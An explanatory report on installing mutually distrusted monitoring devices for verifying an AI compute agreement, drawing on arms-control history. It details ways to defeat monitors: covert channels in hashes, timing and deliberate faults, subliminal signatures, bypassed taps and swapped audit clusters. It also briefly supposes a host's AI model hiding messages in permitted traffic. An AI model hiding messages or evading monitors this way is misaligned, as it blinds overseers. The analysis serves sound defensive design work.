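# Securely installing one party's monitoring devices in a shared verification system

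## What is being installed, and who distrusts whom

Verifying an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) means checking that each party follows its rules. Between rival states, much of that checking would have to happen in data centres, where companies and governments train and run AI models on specialised chips. These buildings hold the owner's secrets, including models, code, training data and customer traffic. A rival checking the owner's conduct will not rely on the owner's word or instruments. One proposal is for both sides to install their own equipment in the same building and compare results. Secure installation means putting that equipment in place without giving either side an opening to cheat. Nuclear arms control has struggled with a version of this problem for decades.

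In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the two presidents agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how that would work.

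The verification system described below is a proposal that nobody has deployed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveyed six layers of possible verification and found that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. Amodo has since reported, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, that it is putting together a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA chips.

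### The host and the inspector

The installation question comes from Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The design has two main parties. The host owns the monitored data centre and its secrets. The inspector demands evidence that the host is complying. (Cankaya's own words for them are "prover" and "verifier".)

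Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the host and the inspector are each a government acting together with all its domestic companies, and each has the most advanced cyberattack capabilities in the world. A dishonest host wants to break the rules without anyone noticing, and Cankaya considers the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. A dishonest inspector wants to steal the host's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and training data, and monitoring equipment inside the host's building would be a convenient way to do it.

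Neither side wants to be seen cheating, which gives the defences a chance of working. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, meaning a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Such a party holds back when the probability of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. The defences therefore need to make the expected loss from each attempt greater than the expected gain, even if they can't stop every attack.

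A treaty between two states would put each of them in both roles. An American agency would inspect data centres in China and a Chinese agency would inspect data centres in the United States, which is how one reader of the forum version of Cankaya's overview understood the scheme. Nuclear arms control has worked this way. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language retelling of Cankaya's design, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what came out of a plant in Utah.

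The double role limits what each state can sensibly ask for, since a government that insists on sealing its own devices against examination abroad will have to admit sealed foreign devices at home. It also means each state knows the system as both device owner and host. Cankaya warns that an attacker could secretly rehearse attacks on a replica of the setup and try only the reliable ones on the real system.

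### One audit from start to finish

A customer sends a prompt to a model in the monitored data centre and gets an answer back. The servers that handle the request are air-gapped, meaning they have no cable or radio connection to anything outside. The design makes an exception for data links that carry a network tap, a device that copies or intercepts the traffic on a link so that someone can record it.

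The prompt and the answer cross the tap mixed with the link's other traffic, such as file transfers, maintenance sessions, and other customers' requests. The tap cannot tell them apart. It divides the stream into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a standard formula derives from a piece of data. Changing one bit of the data produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or find other data with the same hash. So once the inspector holds the hash, the host can later show the original data but cannot substitute different data. This is called a hash commitment, and it gives the inspector a fixed record of everything that crossed the link without revealing the contents.

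The tap sends the inspector only hashes, over an optical fibre that the host can also watch. The host recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap doesn't attach timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so each side records the arrival times itself. The host keeps the plaintext, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that lists its claims about which hashes belong to which jobs.

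Nothing more happens to our request unless the inspector picks that stretch of traffic for an audit, perhaps long afterwards. Cankaya's proposed audit runs as follows.

1. The inspector sends the chosen hashes over a one-way link into the auditing environment, an isolated room of computers inside the host's site.
2. The host supplies the plaintext behind those hashes and the matching entries of the manifest. It adds whatever a computer needs to repeat the calculation exactly, such as the model weights, the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together.
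3. At least three small clusters of computers receive identical copies. The host trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the remaining one. Each cluster reassembles the prompt and the answer from the raw traffic and checks them against the hashes and the manifest.
4. Each cluster reruns the computation and then screens it for compliance. Was the model on the permitted list? Was the use a forbidden one?
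5. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. When all is well the result can be as little as the list of hashes that the inspector asked about. When it isn't, the result can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

An audit can also stop early. If the host cannot produce the plaintext, or produces something that doesn't match the hash, the host fails outright. A rerun that gives a different output is more ambiguous, since the host may have misdescribed the job or something may have broken. If the clusters disagree, no verdict is released and the disagreement triggers an investigation. Cankaya doesn't try to settle what an investigation would involve, which is partly a political question.

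The inspector can bound the share of false records by checking a small random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Three hundred clean checks give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the records are false, and three thousand lower that bound to about 0.1%. These figures don't depend on the size of the data centre. The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it and that the records cover all the traffic.

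### Where each side's devices go in

Cankaya identifies two sets of equipment that handle the host's confidential data and that the inspector relies on but the host distrusts: the taps on the data links and the computers in the auditing environment. Cankaya considers the arrangement a dealbreaker if the host cannot confirm at all times exactly what enters and leaves this equipment.

Equipment of this kind is unilateral, meaning that one party supplies and trusts it and the other party does not trust it. The alternative is a device that both parties trust, such as the network taps that Baker and colleagues describe as "mutually vetted devices". Cankaya advises the field to give very low priority to developing such devices, at least for general-purpose processors and AI chips. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account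 they never got beyond extremely simple chips. The overview therefore accepts distrust of each processor and relies on cross-checks, in which devices trusted by different parties must produce matching outputs before anything is released.

Installation differs considerably between the two places. Taps go onto live links in a working data centre, and a large site would need many of them. They should be as simple as possible, with fixed logic that nobody can reprogram, and they emit only hashes. The auditing environment is small, possibly no more than three racks of servers, but its computers are programmable and work directly on model weights and customer data, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. Guards can watch three racks far more closely than a whole data centre, which partly offsets this risk.

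*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap in more detail, with parts from both the inspector and the host. The inspector controls the processor that computes the hashes. The host controls the next stage, which regulates when the hashes are sent on so that their timing carries no message. Each party also contributes a random-number generator, and the tap combines the two outputs so that neither party controls the result. Whoever installs the tap has to fit together, in the right order, components from two suppliers who distrust each other. The auditing environment is similar in that each party's cluster is foreign to the other.

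Each party also has to know its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the party to be safe. The software alone can be a large amount of code. For one kind of protected computer, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential AI safety audits, lists the firmware, the core of the operating system, the start-up system, the software that runs packaged applications, and the application itself.

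Cankaya's remedy is to split each party's cluster in two. Fast commercial AI hardware (the "executor") does the heavy calculation, and a small, simple computer (the "instructor") holds the host's claimed answer and checks it against the recalculated one. The executor never receives the claimed answer, so a compromised executor cannot pass the test by copying it. For installation, this means the components that most need protection could be much smaller than the racks around them.

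### The open question

Cankaya asks how the parties can "securely install the unilateral devices" in a shared system where they evaluate the host's records and check one another's results, and lists this among the unsolved problems of the auditing environment. Cankaya separately asks how to install the taps securely and supply them with power, but answers neither question. The audit walkthrough starts with a system that is already live, and Cankaya treats specifying a secure setup as out of scope.

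The overview exists as a forum post, marked version 0.2, and as a MIRI working paper dated June 23, 2026. The two texts are nearly the same, with the same limit on scope and the same open questions. Both add that a full design would have to specify how to secure each step of the system's life cycle. The more detailed tap design doesn't fill the gap either, because Cankaya and colleagues assume physical monitoring of the site and do not try to solve it.

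This omission matters more than its place in a list of research questions might suggest. Cankaya makes correct wiring and installation a prerequisite, which guards, access controls and inspections must ensure, and every later check depends on it. If the builders leave one fibre that bypasses the taps, the hashes will still match, the host will still produce the right plaintext on demand, and the audits will find nothing wrong while undeclared results leave through that fibre. The sampling formula doesn't help, because it covers only records that a tap has captured. If someone swaps the inspector's cluster for a lookalike before the room opens, the cross-check compares two computers that the host controls, so their agreement is very weak evidence. A third cluster might still expose the fraud, provided nobody had swapped that one too.

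Installation also weakens the argument from covert adversaries. In a running system, a cheater takes a new risk with every attempt, but a device altered on its way into the building may need to escape notice only once and can then help the cheater for years. Cankaya expects attackers to recognise this. They may prefer to attack the supply chain, the construction work or the hardware itself, because defeating a correctly installed system would require a flaw that open testing had missed. The overview's main defences against such attacks are physical security and inspections of randomly chosen components. Repeating the inspections would restore some of the continuing risk to the cheater, though how much depends on what the host lets the inspector examine.

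### Certification and authentication

Nuclear arms control calls the two kinds of confidence at stake certification and authentication. The terms developed in work on the information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that lets an inspector learn an agreed result about a secret object, such as a warhead, without seeing the measurement behind it. Tolk (2007) defines both in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Certification is the host's process for verifying that the equipment does not reveal sensitive information. Authentication is the process for verifying that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that would falsify the results. It mainly serves the inspector, who has to rely on those results.

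Every device in the AI system would have to pass both authentication and certification, and the two can conflict. Tolk lists random selection as an authentication measure, in which the inspector picks a device by chance and examines it in a trusted laboratory, often destroying it. One certification measure is access control, which allows only trusted personnel to be alone with the equipment after certification. Tolk also notes that random selection is no longer possible once a device has measured a sensitive item.

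Suppose the inspector's computer has spent a month in the auditing environment, working on the host's model weights. The host has good reason to keep it there, since its memory may still hold fragments of those weights. The inspector has reason to want it out, because someone could have altered it during its month in the host's building. A rule against removing the computer protects the host's secrets but also prevents the inspector from examining the device that produced the verdicts. If the inspector's staff do open the computer to look for tampering, the host can no longer be sure what they left inside and has to certify it again.

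The inspector has to finish any destructive examination of a device before the device receives any secrets. After that, the inspector depends largely on seals, enclosures, guards and whatever checks it can run without opening the case. Tolk similarly concludes that warhead measurement systems that nobody can authenticate again after use must have the best available tamper-indicating devices and enclosures.

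## Setting limits on leakage and tampering

Seals, guards and enclosures offer many levels of protection, and neither side can choose among them until it knows how much leakage or tampering it can accept. So the two sides need to agree on a security requirement before they pick any hardware.

Peter Marleau of Sandia described both sides' needs to a joint meeting of American and Chinese arms-control scientists in Beijing (Marleau 2015, *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*). He applies certification and authentication to the whole measurement system, including the procedure and the hardware. Besides a true result, the inspector needs confidence that a relevant measurement took place at all. Marleau adds that the host also doesn't want the inspection to damage the object.

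For a data centre, the two sides' needs could become two statements with blanks for the negotiators to fill in:

- In any 30 days, the inspector learns no more than *B* bits beyond the agreed results, even if every component that the inspector supplied is malicious.
- If the host alters, replaces or deceives the inspector's devices to hide more than a fraction *f* of its computing, the inspector finds out within *T* days with probability at least *q*, even if the host built the room and supplies the power.

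Each limit has a number, a time period, and an assumption about what the attacker controls. No test could confirm a limit of "no leakage". Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit from leaking is probably futile, because attackers have the advantage in very slow covert channels (unintended ways to send information).

### What each side could do to the other

Suppose the inspector is hostile. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), and the later overview describe several things that its equipment could do inside the host's building:

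- copy secrets and send them out over the approved link, hidden in the hashes, in their order or timing, or in an undeclared property of the light
- send them by another route, such as radio or the power line
- carry a backdoor that survives inspection, or arrive as an impostor that someone slipped in among the inspected devices
- fail on purpose, so that the pattern of failures spells out a message
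- change the host's traffic as well as recording it, if the device sits in the line, and so poison a training run or damage the cluster

An inspector can learn about the host's traffic even without a malicious device. If the inspector suspects that a certain file crossed the link, they can hash a copy of it and look for a match among the hashes the tap sent. Cankaya calls this a dictionary attack and proposes splitting the traffic at boundaries that leave an outsider with too many combinations to try. The host therefore has to account for what the inspector can learn from correct outputs as well as from faulty ones.

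A hostile host has physical access to the monitoring devices, so it can route traffic around a tap, swap the tap for a lookalike, alter its firmware, steal its signing key, or cut its power. It can also drop or delay the tap's messages on the way to the inspector.

Cutting the power gains the host very little, though, because the inspector expects a steady supply of hashes and a result for every audit, and would notice a gap. Cankaya points out that a host who disables the monitoring equipment must also make it produce plausible output. For a tap, this means hashes with valid signatures at the expected rate. A made-up hash would fail at its first audit, so the host would do better to commit to a real but innocent job and run the forbidden one secretly. It would then have to run the innocent job too, and comparing total work with the chips' capacity might reveal the discrepancy. In the auditing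 environment, the host would have to control the inspector's and the third party's clusters at the same time and make both give the same false verdict.

The inspector's devices therefore don't have to survive an attack, so long as an attack stops them from producing valid output. A tap that erases its signing key when someone opens the case would meet this requirement.

Either side could also disown a genuine result. The security engineer Ross Anderson describes this problem in a textbook chapter, *Nuclear Command and Control*, using the example of seismic sensors that monitor a nuclear test ban. A government could claim that the official who created the signing key had defected, so anyone might have forged the signature. To address this, the designers had the sensor generate its own key after both sides had sealed the device.

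### When fear of exposure is enough

The inspector's half of the requirement can lean on deterrence. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt to cheat comes to light, *C* the cost of exposure to the cheater, and *G* the gain that the cheater expects. A covert adversary holds back if

*p* × *C* > *G*

With a 5% chance of detection, the harm to the cheater from exposure must be more than twenty times the gain to deter cheating. If the cheater must escape notice sixty times, the chance of at least one detection rises to about 95% (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). Repetition therefore helps the defender more against months of forbidden computing, which would take many such attempts, than against theft of an encryption key, which might take only a few.

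Rehearsal on a replica lowers *p*. Cankaya replies that even a well-rehearsed attack has to get through every layer of defence at once, on every attempt. That is fair, but the parties should still account for rehearsal when they estimate *p*. They need red teams (testers who play the attacker) with their own replica and plenty of time, because testers without that preparation will make the system look safer than it is.

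Deterrence is also weaker when an attack can pass for an innocent fault. A hash mismatch could come from an attack, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or software that mishandled an unusual case. If only a fraction *a* of detected attempts leads to blame, the condition for deterrence becomes *p* × *a* × *C* > *G*. If the inspector notices half of all attempts and one in ten of those leads to blame, the loss from exposure must be more than twenty times the gain. Cankaya expects that treating every mismatch as a violation would quickly destroy the agreement through false alarms.

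One reader of the overview argued that a party could cheat without evading the checks, by keeping its violations within the normal rate of false alarms and letting the inspector learn to dismiss anomalies. The same reader noted that the false-alarm rate comes from the detector, so it limits what any investigator can later establish. Cankaya wants tests to identify the typical false alarms and their causes, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest. Without a measured false-alarm rate, *a* and the strength of the deterrent can only be guessed.

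The condition can also fail because the secret is worth more than the penalty. Since *p* can't exceed 1, even certain detection won't deter a thief when *G* is larger than *C*. Model weights could be such a secret. A government that steals them keeps them even if the theft is discovered, and if it already expects the agreement to collapse, it has little to lose by being caught.

Another reader pointed out that the condition doesn't cover the case where the host complies but its AI model is the adversary. Such a model could hide messages in permitted traffic, and the consequences of exposure might not deter it.

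Deterrence therefore looks like a reasonable basis for limits on the host's cheating, because most such cheating has to go on for a long time to be worthwhile. It is a poor basis for limits on theft by the inspector, which require a cap on the number of bits that can get out, even if the thief doesn't mind being caught.

### Why the limits differ by place

At the servers, the inspector mainly worries that the host will use its own chips for undeclared work and bring the results out past the taps. Cankaya estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips at full use produces about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and that smuggling out 0.1% of that output would take a hidden channel of 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second. Smuggling out 0.01% would take 160 to 320 kilobits per second.

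By the same arithmetic, a channel of one kilobit per second could carry at most about 60 tokens per second, less than a millionth of the cluster's output. Leaking a one-terabyte model through it would take about 250 years. Cankaya considers keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second much more achievable than removing them altogether.

Whether a kilobit per second is tolerable depends on what the agreement forbids. That rate is far too slow to run a secret chatbot service, but a page of plain text could leak in about 16 seconds, and the answer to a weapons-design question might fit on a page. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that secret computations with very short results remain a risk, and would counter it with separate checks on how the chips spend their time.

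The ordinary output of the AI models could leak much more. If a rerun doesn't reproduce an answer exactly, the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and the host can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, which is 40,000 times the one-kilobit limit and enough to move a terabyte in under three days. Exact reruns would prevent this, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software for producing exactly repeatable output from a large commercial model. A limit of one kilobit per second only makes sense if the agreement also requires exact reruns.

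This tolerance does not apply to leaks that reach the inspector. The taps also handle the host's plaintext, and Cankaya allows them to leak only a few bits. The auditing environment needs a limit at least as strict, because the inspector's computers work directly on the host's secrets there. Even one bit can reveal, for example, whether a company trained on a particular dataset.

Encryption keys are also short secrets, typically 256 bits long. Some may pass through the auditing environment, because Cankaya and colleagues propose that a host that encrypts traffic inside its data centre should store the keys with its records, so that the auditing computers can decrypt the records later. A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted data. The overview's rule that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, therefore helps limit the damage from a leaked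 key.

### Simmons and the missile silos

A limit of ten bits may sound strict, but during the Cold War ten bits would have been enough to locate a nuclear missile.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, recounts the case in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). In 1978, the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the plan. Giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor package in each silo would report a single bit, indicating whether the silo held a missile, and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility.

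The Soviet Union needed each report to carry a digital signature (a string of bits that proves who produced a message) that the United States could not forge. The United States needed to be sure that the report contained nothing except the one agreed bit. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify which of the 1,000 silos a report came from, because ten bits can take 1,024 different values. Even two extra bits would narrow the source to about 250 silos.

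Simmons discovered that the signatures themselves could carry the extra bits. Simmons (1985) gives a simple example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. The country hosting the sensor holds a key that decrypts every message, and it checks that each one decrypts to exactly what it expected. Suppose the sensor's builders have secretly arranged two encryption keys, and that messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same text. The host finds the right text and passes the message on. The receiver then works out which key the sensor used and reads a 0 or a 1 from that.

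Ordinary signature schemes can carry much more. Simmons shows this for a scheme by Taher Elgamal, which uses a public prime number *p* and a public base ω. (This *p* is not the probability above.) The signer has a secret number *u* and publishes *k* = ω^*u* mod *p*, the remainder when ω^*u* is divided by *p*. Signing a message *m* takes three steps.

1. The signer picks a random number *r*.
2. It computes *x* = ω^*r* mod *p*.
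3. It finds the *y* that satisfies *m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*), and anyone can check that *k*^*x* × *x*^*y* equals ω^*m* mod *p*. A dishonest signer uses a hidden message in place of the random *r*. An accomplice who knows *u* recovers the message as *r* = (*m* − *ux*)/*y* (mod *p* − 1).

In a small example, *p* = 23, ω = 5 and *u* = 6, which gives *k* = 8. To hide the number 7 in a signature on the message 9, the signer computes *x* = 17 and *y* = 15. The public check succeeds because both sides equal 11. The accomplice recovers the 7 by computing (9 − 6 × 17)/15 (mod 22).

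The host sees a valid signature on a correct message. Simmons, in *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)*, explains that the channel is called "subliminal" because it exists in the open yet escapes detection. In the Elgamal scheme, the hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), experts had already approved the silo protocol when it reached Simmons, whose employer was only helping to design the hardware. The National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, agreed that the flaw existed in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to cost. Some of the history is uncertain. One ScienceBlogs reader doubted that the missile was the Minuteman and suggested the later MX, though the mathematics is the same for either.

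This case matters for AI verification because the taps in Cankaya's design sign the hashes they send. The host can recompute a hash, but not a signature that includes a random number chosen by the device. The remedy in *Nuclear Command and Control* is a fully deterministic signature scheme such as RSA. The requirement should therefore specify a scheme with only one valid signature for each message, so that a tap can't leak information by varying its signatures.

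Simmons later reported a full solution to the problem of making treaty data trustworthy. The 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* links several authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. All the parties would have to collude to forge a record undetected. But the paper assumes that a data-collection system already exists and that parties can cheat only by manipulating the data. It doesn't address how to install the equipment, which is the harder part of the problem for AI.

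### How much a fault can say

A malicious device with deterministic outputs can still vary whether it works at all. In the auditing environment, a wrong answer from the inspector's cluster blocks the result, and the inspector sees that the result is missing.

Suppose the room carries out 1,000 audits a day and the parties tolerate one fault. A malicious device can fail on any one audit or on none, so it can choose among 1,001 patterns. That choice can carry log2(1,001) bits, or about 10, which is enough to identify one silo among a thousand.

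More generally, *n* audits with at most *f* faults carry

log2[C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *f*)] bits,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* audits out of *n*. For 1,000 audits a day, the formula gives these figures:

| Faults allowed per day | Bits per day | Days to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 26 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 14 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 6 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 4 |

These are upper limits. They assume that the inspector can see which audit failed and that no genuine faults garble the message.

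Cankaya's overview gives a lower figure, saying that a deliberate fault can leak "one bit of information" per event, and recommends an agreed budget for the rate of faults. One bit is right if the event is an audit, because each audit either works or fails, so 1,000 audits can carry at most 1,000 bits. But the figure is too low if the negotiators count faults. They might allow five faults a day, believing that these can leak only five bits, when they can leak 43.

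The amount of information a fault carries also rises with the number of audits. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. With one million audits, a single fault carries about 20 bits. The parties therefore can't set a meaningful fault budget until they have fixed the number of audits and decided what the inspector sees when an audit fails.

Faults matter far less at the servers, where the host would be the sender. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If the host faked these failures and chose where in an 8,000-token answer each one occurred, each would carry about 13 bits, or roughly one kilobit a day in total. A limit of one kilobit per second would allow more than that every two seconds. In the auditing environment, however, the same kilobit would be enough to carry four encryption keys.

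### Making faults say less

The most effective remedy is to release results in batches. The clusters could finish the day's audits, repeat any that failed, and then send one message at a fixed time. If that message can only be "all complete" or nothing, a malicious device controls at most one bit a day and needs 256 days to leak a 256-bit key. With a weekly message, it needs almost five years. Batching delays results, and one persistent fault can hold up everyone's.

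A milder version reports how many audits failed but hides which ones. With up to five faults a day, there are six possible counts, which carry about 2.6 bits, so leaking a key would take about 100 days. This would mean changing the overview's default, in which the room returns the hashes that the inspector asked about, because a missing hash identifies the failed audit. The report would also have to leave out error codes and the time of the failure, since the device could vary these to leak more information, and the host's equipment would have to remove timing signals from the message itself.

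For the servers, Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding fake failures that outsiders can't tell from real ones. The host could similarly withhold a few results at random in the auditing environment. This kind of noise slows a leak but doesn't stop it, because a sender can repeat the message.

The results also need a limit. If the inspector could run any test on the host's data, it could test whether the first bit of a key is a 1. Three honest clusters would compute the same answer and release it. Cankaya mentions checking that both parties have signed a program before the room runs it. The requirement should include that check, and the host has to read the programs closely before it signs.

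A hostile host can exploit faults, just as a hostile inspector can. The host's own cluster takes part in every audit, so it can cause a disagreement whenever an audit is about to expose a violation. Suppose that 0.1% of the host's records are false and the inspector checks 1,000 at random each day. On average, one check a day hits a false record. If the parties allow one fault a day and never repeat a failed audit, the host has about a 74% chance of hiding every hit on a given day, but only a 12% chance of doing so for a week. If they instead allow five faults a day, the host has about an 80% chance of hiding every hit for a whole year.

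The inspector should therefore insist that a failed audit stay open until the clusters have repeated it and agreed on a result. The inspector also has reason to want the details that the host wants hidden, since faults concentrated on one customer or one model would be suspicious. The parties could compromise by keeping the full record of failed audits inside the room, with a copy on each party's cluster, and releasing only the total.

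## Choosing who designs and builds each device

The limits on leakage and tampering apply to every device, but the side that didn't build a device has the harder job of checking it. When the host builds a device, it can easily certify it by asking its own engineers whether the device leaks, but the inspector will find it hard to authenticate because it has to rely on a machine designed by the party it suspects.

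### The last party to be alone with a device

*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a Sandia paper by Brotz, defines the supplier as the last party to have had sole control of the equipment, regardless of who bought or sold it. If the host buys a standard commercial instrument and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the inspectors must treat it as the host's own product, because the host could have altered it in the meantime.

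The rule is awkward for a data centre because any handover on the way to the rack can change who counts as the supplier. If the inspector's government builds a cluster at home, but it then spends a weekend in a customs warehouse to which only the host has a key, the cluster becomes host-supplied, and the inspector has to authenticate it as if the host had built it. Likewise, the host's cluster becomes inspector-supplied if the inspector's technician works on it alone for an hour.

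Sole custody of a finished chip doesn't protect a party from anything the designer or factory hid in it. According to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a chip's circuits) are a more common risk in the early stages of design and manufacturing. The parties therefore need to know who designed and made the chips in each device, as well as who last had sole custody of the device.

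### Five ways to supply a device

Brotz describes four supply arrangements. Cankaya's overview relies on a fifth, in which each party brings its own device and the outputs must match.

| Who supplies the device | Certification by the host | Authentication by the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Easy | Hard |
| The inspector | Hard | Easy, until the host is alone with the device |
| Both, part by part | Easy for the host's own parts | Easy for the inspector's own parts |
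| A third party or a commercial seller | Fairly hard | Fairly hard, and harder if the host did the buying |
| Each party brings its own | Hard for the foreign devices, though containment can help | Easy for the inspector's own device, while custody holds |

Nuclear planners expected the host to supply the equipment for measuring secret objects. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) calls this the most likely arrangement. The host would also operate the equipment while the inspectors watched. At the time, the United States was building a storage facility at Mayak in Russia for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons, and the two governments were negotiating over instruments of this kind.

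The inspector's main worry about a host-built device is a "hidden switch", a covert feature that makes the device pass an item it should fail. Testing the device's normal functions won't reveal the switch, because it can stay off until the host triggers it. For example, a host-built network tap could work perfectly for a year and then skip hashing whenever a packet with a certain pattern arrived.

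An inspector-built device avoids that worry but creates several for the host. Brotz notes that certification involves the host's officials for facility safety, physical security and information security, so a foreign computer has to satisfy all three groups before anyone connects it. The host also has to worry that a fault could make the device leak information, as the fault calculations showed.

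Joint construction is meant to let each party provide the parts it cares about most. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes a modular design in which one party can provide a module that the other still trusts, even when the equipment contains complex programmable components. Benz and Tolk believe this design may be a major breakthrough after 30 years of work on the problem. The tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed has a similar structure, with parts from both sides.

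Joint work also lets each side check the device throughout design and construction. In Brotz's scheme, the parties first agree on a complete list of permitted functions. They then compare each design and each built part with the last version they approved, looking for anything missing or added. A party that sees only the finished device can still compare it with the list, but the inspection is harder and the result less certain. However, joint work also teaches both sides the design well enough to rehearse attacks on a replica.

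Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at full link speed with minimal logic, though researchers have mostly solved the problem. Commercial equipment looks neutral and the market for taps is large, but the owners in Cankaya's examples trust their taps. Those examples are a German stock exchange that uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and wiretapping equipment at roughly 100 American service providers.

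Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which a party purchases hardware and software anonymously so that nobody can prepare an altered copy for it. The purchases should include the compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine code) and, where possible, enough critical chips to last the whole agreement, preferably from one production lot. Blind buys work best for cheap, common parts. They don't help if every unit of a product has the same flaw, and few sellers could fill a large order for AI chips without wondering who the buyer was.

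MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes trusted execution environments, a feature of some commercial chips. The chip records what software runs, restricts what that software can do, and reports to the user with a unique cryptographic identity. The user then relies on the chip's maker instead of the machine's operator. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or from their own.

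If each party brings its own computer, the inspector can trust its own computer's result without having to authenticate the host's. The host still has to stop the inspector's computer from leaking information, but it can do much of this from outside by controlling the cables, the power and the room. That is more practical than proving that millions of lines of foreign code and billions of transistors are harmless. However, this approach requires running every audit at least three times.

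Two prototypes offer some evidence that this can work. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, in which a small, simple chip rechecks a larger processor's work before letting any output leave. The checking chip took only 3,543 lines of hardware description code. But TrustGuard assumes that everyone trusts the checking chip, whereas the AI design has several checkers that distrust one another. The other prototype, SAFER PATH, compared results across 30 processor cores, but the cores were identical and on a single chip.

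### What the nuclear laboratories built

Most of the nuclear systems were attempts at a single device that both sides could accept. Their information barriers put the radiation detectors and the analysis computer inside a shielded enclosure that shows only a red or green light. According to Kouzes and Fuller, the enclosure should also keep signals out, so that the host can't operate a hidden switch remotely. A watchdog shuts the system down and erases its data if someone opens it while a secret item is inside.

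Two American systems kept the electronics simple. Cankaya describes CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, as running jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. It gave inspectors only a pass or fail. TRIS, from Sandia, used custom hardware built only to analyze a compressed radiation spectrum, which it compared with a stored reference from an item of the same type. This made the calculation simple, but inspectors had to trust the reference, since a host that supplied a fake item for it could later pass more fakes.

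Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov built the AVNG, with American laboratories as partners. It combined a neutron detector with a gamma-ray detector to detect plutonium and check its mass and isotopic mix. In June 2009 the laboratory demonstrated the system to a Russian and American audience, using several kilograms of plutonium. The audience could see full measurements of unclassified material in open mode, but only the lights in secure mode. The demonstration showed that a host-built system could measure plutonium behind a barrier, but it couldn't rule out a hidden switch, for the reason Kouzes and Fuller give about functional tests.

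Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together, starting in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners practised with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Their work showed that a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one could agree on a design without sharing weapon secrets. But the two are allies, and neither was trying to cheat. Agreeing on a design also doesn't ensure that the installed device matches it, because a party left alone with the device could alter it.

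The most unusual approach uses old processors. In 2001, Kouzes and Fuller suggested that designers might prefer an older processor because it has fewer unnecessary features to check. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser later built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, and nobody in 1975 had reason to hide a switch in it for a future warhead inspection. The remaining doubts are whether a particular chip is genuinely old or a modern counterfeit in an old package, and what the newer parts around it might do.

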